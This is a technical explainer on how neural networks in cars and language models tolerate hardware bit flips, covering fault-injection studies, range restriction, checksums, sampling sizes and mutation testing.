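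Larger networks can have such weak points too. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that OPT-125M, a small language model, occasionally collapsed when bits in its 8-bit weights were flipped at random at a rate of 3 in 10,000. Replaying the flips one at a time revealed individual bits that could cause severe failure.

### Campaigns on classifiers, detectors and steering networks

Researchers inject thousands of faults and count how many silently corrupt the output. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) tested three image classifiers this way. *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) tested three object detectors: YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. Both studies flipped bits in weights and, separately, in intermediate values. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks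 through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) tested six classifiers and two networks that steer a car. It simulated faults in a processor's arithmetic units and pipeline registers by flipping a bit in the result of an operation.

| Networks | What the testers flipped | Injections | Silent corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three image classifiers | One bit of a weight, 32-bit floating point | 10 rounds of 10,000 | 1.8–2.4% |
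| Three image classifiers | One bit of an intermediate value, 32-bit floating point | 10 rounds of 10,000 | 1.3–1.6% |
| Three object detectors | One bit of a weight, 32-bit floating point | 50,000 | 1.5–4.2% |
| Three object detectors | One bit of an intermediate value, 32-bit floating point | 50,000 | 0.4–1.8% |
| Six image classifiers | One bit of an operation's result, 32-bit fixed point | 3,000–5,000 per network | 14.92% on average |
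| Two steering networks | One bit of an operation's result, 32-bit fixed point | 5,000 per network | 20.42% and 24.98% |

The rates depend heavily on the fault model and on what counts as corruption. The fixed-point rates are probably higher partly because many of the bits in a large fixed-point number can change its value a lot. Geissler and colleagues' rates were about four times as high when they injected faults only into the sign and exponent bits. For a classifier, corruption means that a previously correct answer becomes wrong. For a detector, Qutub and colleagues count any image in which the number of missed or false objects changes, even if the fault happens to correct a mistake.

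The percentages also don't measure how often a car would fail, because they apply only once a fault has occurred. Chen and colleagues cite an ISO 26262 limit of 10 random hardware failures per billion hours. If 1,000 bit flips per billion hours reached a network's weights and 2% of them caused dangerous silent errors, there would be 20 failures per billion hours, twice the limit, even though the network tolerated 98% of the flips.

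A silent error in a detector can be severe. In corrupted images, a fault in an intermediate value made YOLOv3 report an average of 333 extra objects on one dataset. Faster R-CNN reported no extra objects but lost between a quarter and a third of its correct detections.

Average precision, the usual score for detectors, can exaggerate such failures or hide them. With faults in its weights, YOLOv3's score on the Kitti driving images fell from 89.4% to 34.4%, although the faults corrupted the results for only about 3% of the images. For Faster R-CNN, the score changed by less than 0.1%, while 0.7% of the images lost over 30% of their correct detections. A team should therefore count affected images, as Qutub and colleagues recommend, and then examine how bad each error is.

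A permanent fault is worse because it affects successive frames. Qutub and colleagues tested YOLOv3 on a 126-frame driving video with single exponent bits stuck at 1. They counted a false object as persistent if it appeared in at least 10 of 15 frames, or about half a second. After adjusting for untested bits, they estimated that 3% of permanent faults in weights would cause persistent false objects. When the fault was in the highest exponent bit of a weight, the probability was 96%, and the false objects covered more than 81% of the image on average.

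### Which bits, layers and number formats matter

Geissler and colleagues traced more than 99% of the silent errors from faults in 32-bit floating-point weights to the highest exponent bit. Most trained weights are close to zero, so that bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The next few exponent bits are almost always 1, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight towards zero, which rarely matters. No flip in a mantissa bit changed a classification.

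The highest exponent bit is one of 32, so it receives only 3.1% of random flips. If it accounts for nearly all the silent errors, an overall rate of 1.8–2.4% means that roughly 58–77% of the flips in that bit changed the answer. The average error rate can therefore be low even when most flips in one bit cause errors.

Intermediate values vary more than weights, so bits other than the highest exponent bit matter as well. In AlexNet, that bit caused only about a quarter of the silent errors from faults in these values. The effect of a fault also depends on where the hardware holds the data. An earlier study of neural network accelerators, which Qutub and colleagues summarise, found that errors in buffers spread to more places than errors in the arithmetic path.

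Layers in language models also differ in how sensitive they are to faults. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) flipped single bits in three models with roughly 4 to 8.5 billion parameters and tested them on 13 tasks. Accuracy fell by at most about 5 percentage points. Faults did more damage in the last three or four blocks of layers, probably because few later calculations remained to dampen the error. Within the last block, a layer that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one was the most sensitive, and a layer that expands the list was the most resilient.

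Flipping the highest exponent bit again did by far the most damage. It reduced one model's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84% to 63%. Huang and colleagues rank quantised integers as the most resilient format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. Float16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the highest one multiplies a small value by 2¹⁶, compared with 2¹²⁸ in float32 and bfloat16. Bfloat16 has the same eight exponent bits as float32 but half as many bits in total, so a random flip is twice as likely to hit an exponent bit.

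Some language models contain many specialised subnetworks, called "experts", and use only a few for each input. In one such model, faults in the weights did less harm because many hit experts that were not in use. The part that chooses the experts was very sensitive to faults, but it contains less than 0.1% of the parameters. Two bit flips in the same weight reduced accuracy by about 2 points more than one flip did, which matters because error-correcting memory often repairs a single flip but not two.

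These results for language models may also hold for the transformers in newer perception systems. But answering questions is a different task from locating pedestrians, so a car maker would have to repeat the experiments on its own network.

Hardware faults can also occur during training. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into the matrix multiplications of GPUs that were training language models. Some faults caused a brief jump in the loss, while others changed the weights permanently. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that the largest immediate error is not always the most harmful, because some errors fade as training continues and others bias later updates. Such damage is already part of the trained model when the network reaches the car, so injecting faults into the finished unit would not reveal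 it.

### Stuck bits in a battery charge estimator

Skoglund and colleagues corrupted the inputs of their battery charge estimator instead of its weights. They used stuck-at faults, which hold one bit permanently at 0 or 1. The experiment worked as follows:

1. They took recorded voltage, current and temperature measurements from a battery as it discharged, scaled to values between 0 and 1 and stored as 64-bit floating-point numbers.
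2. They chose one of the three inputs and held one of bits 3 to 64 at 0 or 1 for the whole discharge.
3. They ran the network on the corrupted data and compared its charge estimates with those from the original data.

Faults in the exponent bits caused large errors, and faults in the digit bits mattered less the closer they were to the end of the number. Faults in the voltage data caused the largest errors in the charge estimate, followed by faults in the current and temperature data. The size of the input error did not predict this order. Holding a bit at 0 distorted the temperature data most, yet the temperature faults affected the charge estimate least. Engineers would therefore have to run the network to find out which sensor needs the most protection.

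The effect of a stuck bit also depended on how full the battery was. Bits 3 to 10 of the scaled measurements were already 1, so holding them at 1 changed nothing, while holding them at 0 made the reading far too small. Bit 11 is 1 for values from 0.5 to 1 and 0 for values from 0.25 to 0.5. With bit 11 stuck at 1, the voltage input was correct at first but became four times too large once its scaled value fell below 0.5. The estimate was wrong mainly below 44% charge, so a test with a nearly full battery would have missed the fault.

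A simple range check on the input could catch some of these faults. With bit 11 stuck at 1, a scaled voltage of 0.4 becomes 1.6, which is outside the permitted range. A bit stuck at 0 is harder to detect because it can turn 0.8 into almost 0, which is still within the range. Detecting that fault would require checking whether the voltage dropped too suddenly or did not fit the other measurements.

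Skoglund and colleagues left out bits 1 and 2 because the resulting values might be large enough to crash the program. That reason applies to bit 2, the highest exponent bit, but not to bit 1, which only changes the sign. A safety test should include both, since engineers also need to know whether the software handles a crash safely. The data covered only discharging at room temperature, so they left out overcharging, the most serious hazard. The experiment also put the faults in the scaled numbers, whereas a real sensor fault would affect the reading before scaling. The experiment shows that the network is sensitive to bad inputs, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the car.

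### Range restriction

The most harmful flips usually produce huge numbers, so software can catch many of them by limiting the values in each layer. Chen and colleagues call their version Ranger:

1. Engineers run the network on part of the training data (20% in their tests) and record the highest and lowest value after each activation function.
2. A program inserts limits at these points and after later steps that cannot increase the values, such as taking the largest of several.
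3. While the network runs, the software replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself.

The results varied between networks:

| Network | Silent corruption without Ranger | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers (average) | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Comma.ai steering network | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Nvidia Dave steering network | 20.42% | 7.35% |

Ranger increased computation by 0.53% on average and did not reduce any network's accuracy. It helped Dave less because Dave's last step converts its result into an angle in radians with a function that can turn a small error into a large one. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Dave that outputs degrees, and it was more accurate and more resilient. They did not inject faults into the last layer, where range limits don't help, and they assumed that error correction protects the memory. They tested each network on only ten inputs.

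Geissler and colleagues also tested Ranger against faults in weights and found it much less effective against them. Setting out-of-range values to zero worked better, perhaps because most correct values are closer to zero than to the upper limit. This reduced silent corruption from weight faults by a factor of more than 50, to about 1% or less, even though they injected faults only into sign and exponent bits. In a test on traffic camera images, the most common dangerous error from weight faults was mistaking a pedestrian for a car. Setting out-of-range values to zero prevented over 99% of these errors.

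Correcting values without reporting them can hide a fault, as the example network shows. The first neuron's output never exceeds 2 in normal operation. If a fault makes it infinite at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25, Ranger replaces infinity with 2, and y becomes 1.75 instead of 0.5. An infinite distance would have been an obvious error, but 1.75 looks normal. In a large network, many other neurons usually outweigh one wrong value, but this network has only two neurons. The software should therefore report every value it corrects. In the classifier tests, at least 98.9% of silent errors came with an out-of-range value, so these reports would catch nearly all of them.

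Range restriction cannot catch the flipped sign in the first neuron, because the neuron's output stays between 0 and 1.

### Checksums and repeated calculations

A checksum can detect the flipped sign. The two weighted sums in the example network's first layer add up to 2·x1, because (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1. After the sign flip, they add up to 2·x1 − 2·x2. A program that compares the total with 2·x1 can therefore detect the fault whenever x2 is above 0. For larger layers, engineers can derive similar formulas from the weights in advance.

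Huang and colleagues use a variant that adds up the inputs instead of the weights. They apply it only to layers whose output is no longer than their input. It prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss from faults while covering about 31% of the matrix multiplication work, so it should take much less computation than checking every layer. However, their formula uses the same stored weights for the calculation and the check, so it would not detect a weight that was already wrong in memory. Engineers can detect such errors by using totals calculated in advance or by checking the weights file regularly while the car is running. A checksum at power-on, as in the helicopter system, misses bit flips that occur later.

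Another option is to repeat a calculation and compare the results. Running the whole network twice roughly doubles the computation. Huang and colleagues repeated only the step that produces the first word of an answer. This detected 82% of harmful faults and delayed that word by 3.4%. A perception network doesn't produce words, but a team could repeat its most sensitive layers. Repetition misses a permanent fault that causes the same error both times.

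### How many injections a team needs

If testers inject *n* random faults, they can estimate the failure rate *p* to within a margin *E* when

n ≈ z²·p·(1 − p)/E²,

where z is 2.58 for 99% confidence. In the worst case, p = 0.5, a margin of 1 percentage point requires about 16,600 injections. The total grows quickly if the team wants a separate rate for each layer and bit position.

Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, reduce the total by grouping values for which a flip has a similar effect. For example, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ but turns 2 into 0, so these two values belong in different groups. The method injects more faults into groups that are common or hard to predict, then weights each group's result by how often its values occur. The table shows how many injections into intermediate values each approach needs for a margin of 1 percentage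 point at 99% confidence:

| Network | Every possible fault | Earlier sampling method | TreeFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8, a small image classifier | 9.4 million | 740,354 | 34,934 |
| DeiT-Base, an image transformer | 232 million | 1.78 million | 26,970 |

TreeFI took 28 minutes for ResNet8 instead of more than seven hours. Bires and colleagues also tested every fault in that network and confirmed that TreeFI's estimates were within the margin. They could not run this check on the transformers. So far, the method covers only single bit flips in 32-bit floating point, and it is meant to speed up sampling, not to make the faults more realistic.

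A margin of error of 1 percentage point is also too large for a well-protected network. If the true rate of silent errors is 0.44%, a team could not conclude from the result that the rate is above zero. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.01%, the team needs about 30,000 random injections with no silent errors.

Random fault injection could still miss a few critical bits. Suppose a network has 100 million 8-bit weights, and flipping any one of ten of its 800 million bits can make it collapse. A test with 30,000 random flips has only a 0.04% chance of hitting one of those ten. Missing them matters little if all bits are equally likely to fail, but a lot if an attacker can choose which bit to flip. In that case, a team has to search for critical bits directly.

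### What a resilient network can still get wrong

Fault injection compares a network's output under a fault with its fault-free output, so a network that withstands bit flips can still misclassify a scene. A detector that always outputs "no pedestrian" would do well in these tests, as it does in a robustness proof. Chen and colleagues used only inputs that their networks handled correctly without faults. One of those networks, ResNet-18, misclassified 37% of its validation images on working hardware, with or without Ranger.

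To find such mistakes, a team needs tests with labels or requirements. Fault injection can help to judge how good those tests are.

### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, engineers create many slightly faulty versions of a program, called mutants, and run their tests on each one. If a test reveals the difference, it "kills" the mutant. The mutation score is

(killed mutants) / (all mutants that behave differently from the original).

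The second number leaves out equivalent mutants. These survive because they behave the same as the original program, as *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025) explains. For example, swapping the example network's two neurons together with their weights produces an equivalent mutant.

Flipping the sign of one weight at a time gives six mutants of the example network. A single test with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25 that passes if y ≥ 0 kills two of them. The other four never give a negative output, so adding inputs would not kill them. If the test instead requires the correct output of 0.5, it kills all six. The low score is therefore due to the weak requirement, not to too few test inputs.

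Mutation can also reveal missing test inputs. The network with the weight of 1.02 is a mutant that passes the test y ≥ 0 at this point, even though the test achieves full neuron coverage. Adding the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 would detect the mutant.

Engineers can create mutants of real networks after training, for instance by changing weights or deleting neurons, or before training, by changing the data or the training program. Changing a trained network's weights is quick, and Salay and Czarnecki suggest it for fault injection. But *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) dismisses mutants made after training as impractical because they represent real development faults poorly. *MuFF* (2025) disagrees and proposes new ways to create them. It also describes DeepCrime, a tool that changes networks before training in 35 ways based on real faults.

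Mutants created before training are more relevant to a safety team. For example, engineers could remove every wheelchair user from the training data, retrain the pedestrian detector and run their usual tests. If the new detector misses wheelchair users but still passes, the test set probably contains too few of them. Flipping bits in the original detector probably wouldn't reveal this gap.

Training is partly random, so a mutant may fail a test by chance. To account for this, Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, train the original and the mutant several times and calculate how often the original gets an input right while the mutant gets it wrong. This makes the method slow. They cite an analysis of LeNet-5, a very small network that reads handwritten digits, that took more than 123 hours. By choosing mutants that are hard to kill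 and resemble real faults, they reduced the number of mutants by up to 55.6%. Even so, a team that needs days to train its detector could train only a few mutants, and should probably choose them from the faults it fears most.
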